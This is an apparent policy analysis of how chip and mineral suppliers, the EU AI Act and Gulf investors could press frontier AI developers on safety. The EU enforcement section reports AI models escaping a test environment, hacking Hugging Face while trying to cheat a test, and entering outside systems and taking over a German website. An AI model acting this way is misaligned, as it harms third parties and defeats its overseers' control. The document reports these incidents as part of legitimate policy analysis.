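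### Japanese chemicals and tools

Japan's strength is spread over many products. Its companies make roughly nine-tenths of the photoresist for the most advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with it and develop it for EUV lithography. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers can't stockpile years' worth. They also test a new supplier's product at length, because a slight impurity can ruin whole batches of wafers. A complete Japanese cut-off could therefore stop advanced factories, including those in Taiwan and South Korea, within months.

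In 2019 Japan put much milder pressure on South Korea. Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War. In July Japan began requiring individual licences to export photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, officially for security reasons. Korean factories kept running. The controls prompted companies to find other suppliers and the South Korean government to fund domestic production, and the government held its position for more than three years. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new Korean president proposed compensating the victims from a Korean fund. The change of president probably explains the settlement better than the controls do.

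### How China used rare earths against the United States

China is the clearest recent example of a supplier changing American policy, but it is a developer state, so its case can't show what an outsider could achieve. Rare earths are 17 metals used in, among other things, the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

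In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. On 29 September the United States issued its "affiliates rule", the extension of export restrictions that covered Nexperia. China responded on 9 October with its widest controls so far, adding five metals, refining equipment and some battery materials. The controls also covered products made abroad with even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, as Bloomberg Government's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes. The United States had long claimed similar reach over chips through its foreign direct product rule. In response to China's controls, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

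The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and agreed to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl exports. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and both sides suspended port fees, according to Caixin's *Energy Insider* (2025). Trump also agreed to lower tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent (*China to suspend new REE export controls for 1 year*).

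In an interview quoted by Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington was suspending its rule "in return for" the suspension of China's licensing regime. Such direct evidence that foreign pressure led the United States to suspend a rule is rare. China's gain was still fairly modest, because the rule was six weeks old when the suspension took effect and the older American controls on advanced chips remained.

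China also kept its leverage. The April licences stayed in force, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that China could reinstate the suspended rules. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that after the truce American imports of mixed and alloyed rare earths from China were 60 percent below their usual level, and the United States received no yttrium. None of China's other major trading partners had a similar shortfall. In November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while talks on a longer trade deal continued (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

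Control of refining made this possible. Many countries have rare-earth ore, but a mine elsewhere is of little use if its ore has to go to China for separation, and new refineries take years to build. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, observes that a country with a near-monopoly over refining exercises power through export licences rather than prices. Officials can refuse a licence for sales to an American arms maker while granting one for sales to a German car company, which gives other buyers less reason to side with Washington.

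China could also bear the retaliation. Rare earths make up a very small share of its exports, yet a factory that lacks a few magnets may have to stop. When the United States raised tariffs, China's economy was large enough for it to respond with its own. China therefore met all three of Dylan's conditions for leverage, while the Netherlands clearly met only the first.

### Cobalt, nickel, copper and helium

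Few poorer states have anything comparable. The production shares in this table are approximate, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Material | Main producers | Substitutes and stocks | Effect of a cut-off on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo, about 70% of mining | Many batteries need none; chips use tiny amounts; traders and refiners hold stocks | Very small |
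| Nickel | Indonesia, more than half of mining | Other alloys and battery types; large exchange stocks | Very small |
| Copper | Chile, about a quarter of mining; Peru and Congo, about a tenth each | Aluminium for many power cables; scrap; exchange stocks | Dearer data centres and power lines, over a year or more |
| Helium | United States and Qatar, together about two-thirds or more | Few substitutes in chipmaking, though factories can recycle it; hard to store for long | Possible trouble at chip factories within months |

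Helium is the most promising of the four because chipmakers use it to cool wafers and can't keep large reserves. But they use only a fraction of the world's supply and can outbid most other customers, so Qatar would have to cause a very widespread shortage to hurt them. The United States also produces a lot of helium itself.

Congo and Indonesia have both restricted exports, though neither was trying to influence AI. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise prices, which a glut had pushed to their lowest in about nine years. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it produced in 2024. Prices had more than doubled by the end of 2025.

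Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, so that companies would have to build smelters in Indonesia. Companies built them, with Chinese firms in the lead. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the organization's appeals body, which had no judges, and kept the ban.

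Congo and Indonesia largely got what they wanted, so a poorer state can use a mineral as leverage. But their demands were easy to meet. Buyers could pay more for cobalt, and companies that built smelters in Indonesia gained access to cheap ore. No buyer could meet a demand for safer AI on its own, because that would take a decision from Washington or Beijing. Congo would also find it hard to aim an embargo at American developers, because most of its cobalt goes to China for refining and Chinese refiners would lose supply first.

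### Whether Pax Silica ties suppliers' hands

Many of these suppliers have joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains that the Dutch signed up to in June. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, founded it in December 2025, and its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan only as a guest.

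The *Pax Silica Declaration* promises cooperation on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, and calls for reducing "excessive dependencies". The Singaporean government described it as non-binding (MDDI (2025)). It contains no duty to keep supplying anyone, so the Japanese government could withhold photoresist without breaking any promise in it.

Two later documents go further. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supporting "pro-innovation" rules and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". A signatory could still ask for testing of the most dangerous models, but American officials would cite the statement in response. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco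 Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion and supply disruptions, and proposed five working groups. The text imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Still, a signatory that cut off supplies to the United States would be causing the kind of disruption it had agreed was important to address.

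The State Department has also drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and a rival group. Reuters obtained the draft in August but could not establish when it would be sent or whether the wording would change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that the trigger was Kazakhstan, a mineral-rich country that had joined both the American initiative and its Chinese counterpart. The draft never names China, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that the letter's objection to "duplicative initiatives" could apply to groups that have nothing to do with Beijing. It might well apply to a group of chip suppliers that wanted to press for AI safety.

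Members get, or are at least promised, something in return. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the department had spent. The initiative also regularly brings together the officials from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands who would have to organise any joint threat. Some Indian commentators saw it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the United States convenes the meetings, so the members are unlikely to use them to plan pressure on Washington.

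Pax Silica thus restrains its members politically but has no legal force. It may affect leverage more by diversifying supply. If it succeeds in creating several sources for each input, no single supplier will have much leverage.

### Would a supplier ruin itself?

A common objection to all these threats is that carrying them out would be self-destructive. TSMC earns about 70 percent of its revenue in the United States, according to Michigan Public, so a Taiwanese embargo would immediately cripple the island's most important company. South Korea would lose much of its export boom. Both countries also depend on American military protection. American officials know this and could reasonably assume that neither government would follow through. Brookings opposes even describing these positions as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

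A government that feared for its country's survival might see the costs differently. Suppose an embargo cost a country 20 percent of its national income for five years, or one year's income in total, and an AI catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of fifty years' income. The embargo would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is real could easily believe that a long pause would do that.

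The calculation also depends on how much the embargo would reduce the risk, though, and a country in great danger may not be able to do much about it. Like a Dutch embargo, a Taiwanese or Korean one might slow only American developers. Taiwan could also lose American protection, which might be as dangerous as the AI it was trying to stop. A Taiwanese threat would be most believable if the island had already lost that protection or was about to, because it would be desperate. But its government would then be asking for military help, and the testing of AI models would be a low priority.

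The United States would also have to believe that the supplier was desperate. A government that really expected a catastrophe would probably already be accepting smaller losses to prevent one, by refusing some sales or paying for monitoring. South Korea, by contrast, spent 2026 arranging to sell more memory over longer periods.

Threats to withhold exports would be more credible if the demands were smaller. South Korea could, for example, license memory exports only to data centres whose operators report their largest training runs. Complying would cost a buyer much less than finding other memory, and South Korea would lose few sales if most buyers complied. The US government would still have to tolerate the condition, which American officials could treat as a foreign rule imposed on their companies.

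Suppliers could also build the checks into the hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes that they consider requiring chip manufacturers to include monitoring mechanisms, which could distinguish training a model from ordinary use. It also argues for keeping the supply chain concentrated, so that inspectors would have fewer factories to watch. Taiwan and South Korea would be natural places to start, but existing mechanisms are mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by states.

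## The EU AI Act and conditions on market access

A government that supplies nothing developers need can still set conditions on what they sell within its borders. The European Union has gone furthest in doing so. No chip or mineral supplier has ever asked for safer AI, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

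### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Every developer must document its model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

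The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. That threshold is a tenth of the Californian one that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers, so the duties probably cover Mistral's newest model as well as American and Chinese ones. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks. Models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), but companies replace frontier models so quickly that this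 hardly matters.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It tests each new model against those limits, normally with help from outside evaluators, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) from theft, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Because developers choose their own limits, how far the Code restrains them depends largely on how hard the AI Office questions those choices.

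Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that its managers minded other parts of the Code more than the safety duties. Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that refuse, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that they can expect more requests for information than signatories, and more detailed ones.

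### What the Commission can do to a developer

Christoph describes three powers that the Commission is meant to use in order. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Finally, it can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

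The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, this would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3 percent maximum for those offences.

The largest fine, 3 percent of a year's turnover, equals about eleven days' revenue. A company might accept that to release a model before its competitors. Removal from the market is a stronger threat. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing those sales would cost it more than the largest fine after about eight weeks.

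### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission's first cases arose before it had the power to act on them. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

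On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties. With so many recipients, the requests look more like a general inspection than a response to the two incidents.

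The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI agents took over a German website. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had received an incident report, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never publicly raised a recall over a specific incident before.

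In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

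By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more detail. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is about more than paperwork, because a developer that can't monitor its model can't easily show that it has the model under control.

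Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore neither fined a developer under the Act nor publicly ordered one to change a model.

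An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exempts the July incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The question matters beyond these cases because some of the worst accidents could happen inside a company before it sells anything, when a law that starts at the point of sale would not yet apply.

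The AI Office is also small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

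Formal cases can take years. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened now would end in late 2028, long after OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced the models concerned. Binding commitments could produce a result sooner.

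### What developers have changed

Incident reporting is the clearest change. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the July incidents before the public knew, and European officials can now demand details that companies could previously refuse to give. But California's law on frontier developers also covers safety incidents, so the companies would have had to report some of them to an American authority anyway.

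Access to models has changed less. In the spring, before the new powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Regnier said that from August the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under its new powers.

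The evidence is weakest for changes in how companies build and test models. Anthropic added safeguards before it resumed external cybersecurity tests, according to PYMNTS, but embarrassment and pressure from other governments could explain that just as well as the Act could. The leading American developers had also published safety frameworks before the Code existed. No developer is publicly known to have delayed, retrained or withdrawn a model because of the Act. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies now pushing for industry-led safety standards in the EU, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, so they apparently expect the rules to matter.

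### American retaliation and Leicht's argument

The American government treats EU technology rules as a trade dispute. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

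The Commission went ahead with both fines, so threats have not stopped it from enforcing its technology laws, though they may have kept the penalties low. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than €30 billion. The Google fine was less than 3 percent of that maximum, but regulators rarely impose the largest fine they can, so the gap doesn't prove that the threats reduced it.

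The EU has also softened the AI Act by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act that concerns frontier developers, stayed on schedule.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that this kind of regulation works only while it attracts little attention. In Leicht's account, mid-level officials agree on technical rules, companies build departments to comply with them, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may have succeeded this way. But each new law meets resistance earlier, and AI is now a central concern of governments. If a provision became a real burden, a frontier developer could quickly enlist the American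 administration against it. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic president would want Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

Leicht's essay is less critical of the Code's safety chapter, calling it a very effective tool for implementing the Act. But Leicht doubts whether anyone will enforce the chapter once it hurts, and whether it adds enough transparency beyond Californian law to justify the effort. Leicht also sees political drawbacks: American campaigners for AI safety now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules, and European governments use scarce influence in Washington on a problem that voters may not consider theirs. Leicht would prefer non-developer states to prepare for misuse and economic disruption at home.

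Events since August are some evidence against this. The Commission sent its requests, and may soon open investigations, amid intense public attention that came largely from the accidents. A rogue agent that takes over a German website gives European politicians a domestic reason to act. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain used the incidents to urge EU leaders to enforce the Act in full, up to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to independently verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Uuk adds that European leaders hope the American midterm elections have weakened Trump enough to make a global agreement on AI easier.

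However, answering questions takes a developer little effort, so Leicht's prediction about burdensome rules remains untested. Schwab and colleagues set out this argument in their mapping and also think it can't yet be settled from the published record. A better test would be for the Commission to order OpenAI or Anthropic to restrict a model, and for the order to stand after Washington threatened tariffs.

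### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

Even firm enforcement of the AI Act would make the world safer only if developers also applied its rules outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The effect is strongest when making a separate version of a product for Europe costs more than selling the European version to everyone.

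Schwab and colleagues describe two views of whether AI can be divided in this way. On the sceptical view, which they attribute to Christoph, the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to keep a second, weaker set. AI compliance, on this view, mostly adds documents to an unchanged model. A company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost, because most of the expense is in building the model. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the rules require changes to the model itself and regulators specify those changes early enough.

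Iradukunda, cited for the opposing view, argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice already affect the model as a whole. On this view, the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it, because customising a model for each market would be too expensive.

The answer differs from one measure to another. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Measure | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
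|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and customers | Yes, though anyone can read what it publishes |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the results hold for every copy of the model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Separate filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, by the user's location |
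| Delaying or cancelling a release | Yes, by launching everywhere else |

Iradukunda is therefore right about security and testing, which matter a great deal. A company that has told a European regulator in writing that its model can help someone make a pathogen would also find it awkward to sell it in Texas without safeguards. But withholding a model would do the most to slow a reckless developer, and that decision is among the easiest to confine to Europe.

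If an American developer blocked dangerous requests only from users in Europe, someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital. The Commission could argue that such a filter fails to reduce the risk to Europe and demand one that works worldwide. The US government would be most likely to retaliate against this kind of demand, since it would dictate how an American company treats American customers.

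### Keeping a model out of Europe

Developers can also respond to European rules by selling elsewhere, as technology companies have done several times, mostly over privacy and competition law. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Meta's licence for the image-processing models it released in 2024 excluded people and companies based in the EU. In June 2026 Apple was still withholding its Siri AI assistant from the EU. Virkkunen replied that the decision was Apple's own and that nothing in the Digital Markets Act prevented a launch, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

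A regulator can win such a confrontation if its demand is modest. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with an age check and a form that let people throughout Europe object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made these changes for one medium-sized market, but it didn't have to alter the model.

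An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of complying with a demand matters. Suppose a new model would earn 100 a month worldwide, 20 of it in Europe, and the Commission demands tests that take an extra month. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer 100, while delaying it only in Europe would cost 20, so the developer would launch elsewhere first. Now suppose the Commission instead demands a safeguard that must be trained into the model and would reduce earnings by 5 percent wherever it was used. Adopting it everywhere would cost 5 a month, much less than the 20 lost by leaving Europe. A separate European version would reduce earnings by only 1 a month, so the developer would make one only if maintaining it cost less than 4 a month. The EU could therefore use access to a market of this size to secure inexpensive, lasting safeguards, but not a worldwide pause.

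If a developer did leave, Europe would lose the model's benefits, including its help with network defence, and would still bear most of the risk. This gives the Commission a reason to keep models available. In late May, a few months before it gained the power to restrict models, its officials were preparing to visit Anthropic to ask the company to make Mythos available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The US government can also limit foreign access to models, so Europe could lose a model even if its developer wanted to stay.

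Conditions on market access give the EU even less leverage over companies that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese developers do. The Act's duties on systemic-risk models apply to these companies too, and regulators can easily act against a European company that builds a product on such a model. But the Commission can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a developer that gives its model away may have few European sales to lose.

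### Rules in other non-developer states

Leaving would cost a developer far more if other large markets made the same demands. In the invented example, governments whose markets are together worth 60 a month could ask for three times as much as Europe alone. Few other governments have made such demands in law. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, regulatory guidance, codes, national strategies and bills of their twenty jurisdictions for them. They recorded each provision separately under one of four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provision.

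Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the areas as of 30 July 2026, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities would usually have to wait until someone had caused harm. Several governments have set up bodies that evaluate models, but almost none can act on what they find.

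The 22 percent figure should be read with care because it gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a power to ban a model. It matters more for leverage that no binding rule outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, which is true however the provisions are counted. A developer that left the European market today could sell an untested model in the other mapped jurisdictions without breaking such a rule.

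Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for developers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several richer countries. Google is unlikely to redesign a model for Kenyan customers alone. But if Brazil or India copied the European duties closely, a developer that already complied in Europe would have little more to do, while one that wanted to avoid the duties would have to give up another large market.

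## Gulf money and data centres

Developers need capital, customers, electricity and sites for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have offered them all of these. The three governments control most of the funds and companies involved, so they could set conditions directly, whereas South Korea would first have to overrule private owners. There is no public record of a Gulf investor or host asking a frontier developer for a safety measure. The United States, by contrast, has used the Gulf's need for American chips to make the region's leading AI company give up its Chinese suppliers.

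### What Gulf funds have invested

The most active Gulf investor in frontier AI is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm founded by the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In mid-2026 MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors in this way.

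MGX took part in each of the large funding rounds that Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists for the first half of the year. According to EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio*, the Qatar Investment Authority had backed Anthropic before MGX co-led the company's February round. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatari fund invested again in May. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said in February that it had invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI.

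| Round in 2026 | Total raised | Gulf investors | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, January | $20 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain | $3 billion from Humain; rest not public |
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | MGX, as one of several co-leaders | Reportedly hundreds of millions from MGX |
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | MGX, as a co-leader | Not public |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Not public |
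| OpenAI, November | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion to follow | A group of UAE funds including MGX | Reportedly billions |

An investor can co-lead a round without providing much of the money. Before the February round, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing "hundreds of millions of dollars", at most about 3 percent of the eventual total. MGX's whole stake in Anthropic is worth far more. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading in November. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic had hoped for, that gain implies a stake of at least 1.3 percent.

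### Could developers replace the money?

Abu Dhabi's MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. That maximum equals 2.4 percent of the $416.6 billion that AI companies raised in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend around $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly using cash from their own businesses. Google and Meta could therefore keep building frontier models even if every Gulf fund stopped investing.

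Anthropic could manage without the Gulf too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of its stock market filing, finds that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. However, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that it has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But since November it has also been able to sell shares to the public.

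OpenAI depends more on Gulf money. In September it hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. In early October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that UAE funds might provide as much as $10 billion, and that OpenAI had set the price itself instead of negotiating it with a lead investor. Three weeks later OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By November it had also cut the size of the round by at least a third, and the UAE group was expected to be the largest investor, while SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were discussing only hundreds of millions of dollars each (钛媒体, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*).

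Losing the UAE's money that month would clearly have hurt OpenAI, and investors who held back got a better price. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, its existing shareholders give up an extra quarter of one percent of the company, worth roughly $3 billion. An outside evaluation of a new model costs far less. The UAE funds could probably have asked for one as a condition of investing, and OpenAI would have had a financial reason to agree.

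The investors could not have asked for much more. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report that OpenAI had over $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. Even the full $20 billion covers about 3 percent of that. OpenAI also had annualised revenue of around $50 billion. Agreeing to slow its research would have cost the company more than refusing and looking for the money elsewhere. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and after that it will depend even less on a few large private investors.

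### What rights the shares carry

Gulf funds have bought a share of the profits but very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of stock gives the company's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect most of the board. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which mainly go to strategic business partners, carry none. The founders can outvote MGX and the Qatari fund on general matters whichever of these shares the funds hold.

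Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint the company's directors, so an investor can't gain a board seat just by buying more shares. No Gulf fund is publicly known to have a seat on either company's board.

Large private investors often receive financial information that the public does not, but they normally lose this right when the company lists its shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a sworn statement for a lawsuit brought by Musk that OpenAI's investors would also lose access to confidential information if they made "non-passive" investments in rivals. MGX has backed two rivals, though OpenAI may regard those investments as passive.

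An investor without voting rights can still attach conditions to money it has not yet paid. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A Gulf fund could in principle make a payment depend on a safety test in the same way. It would need to promise enough money for the developer to accept the condition, and be willing to withhold the money if the developer failed the test.

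### What Gulf investors have asked for

When MGX invested in Anthropic in May, it said it was excited to support the company's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", according to The National (2026). The statement echoed Anthropic's own announcement and praised work the company was already doing, so it is not evidence that MGX asked for anything.

MGX's board reviewed its investments in October, three months after the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Varghese, directors noted strong revenue growth at both companies, which were preparing for possible stock market listings. Nothing either company has announced since then suggests that MGX asked for a change, though a short newspaper account may leave things out and investors can raise worries in private.

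The UAE's public requests have mostly been for technology. Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi at the start of November, while the funding round was still open. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the agreements covered uses of AI in government permits and in investment.

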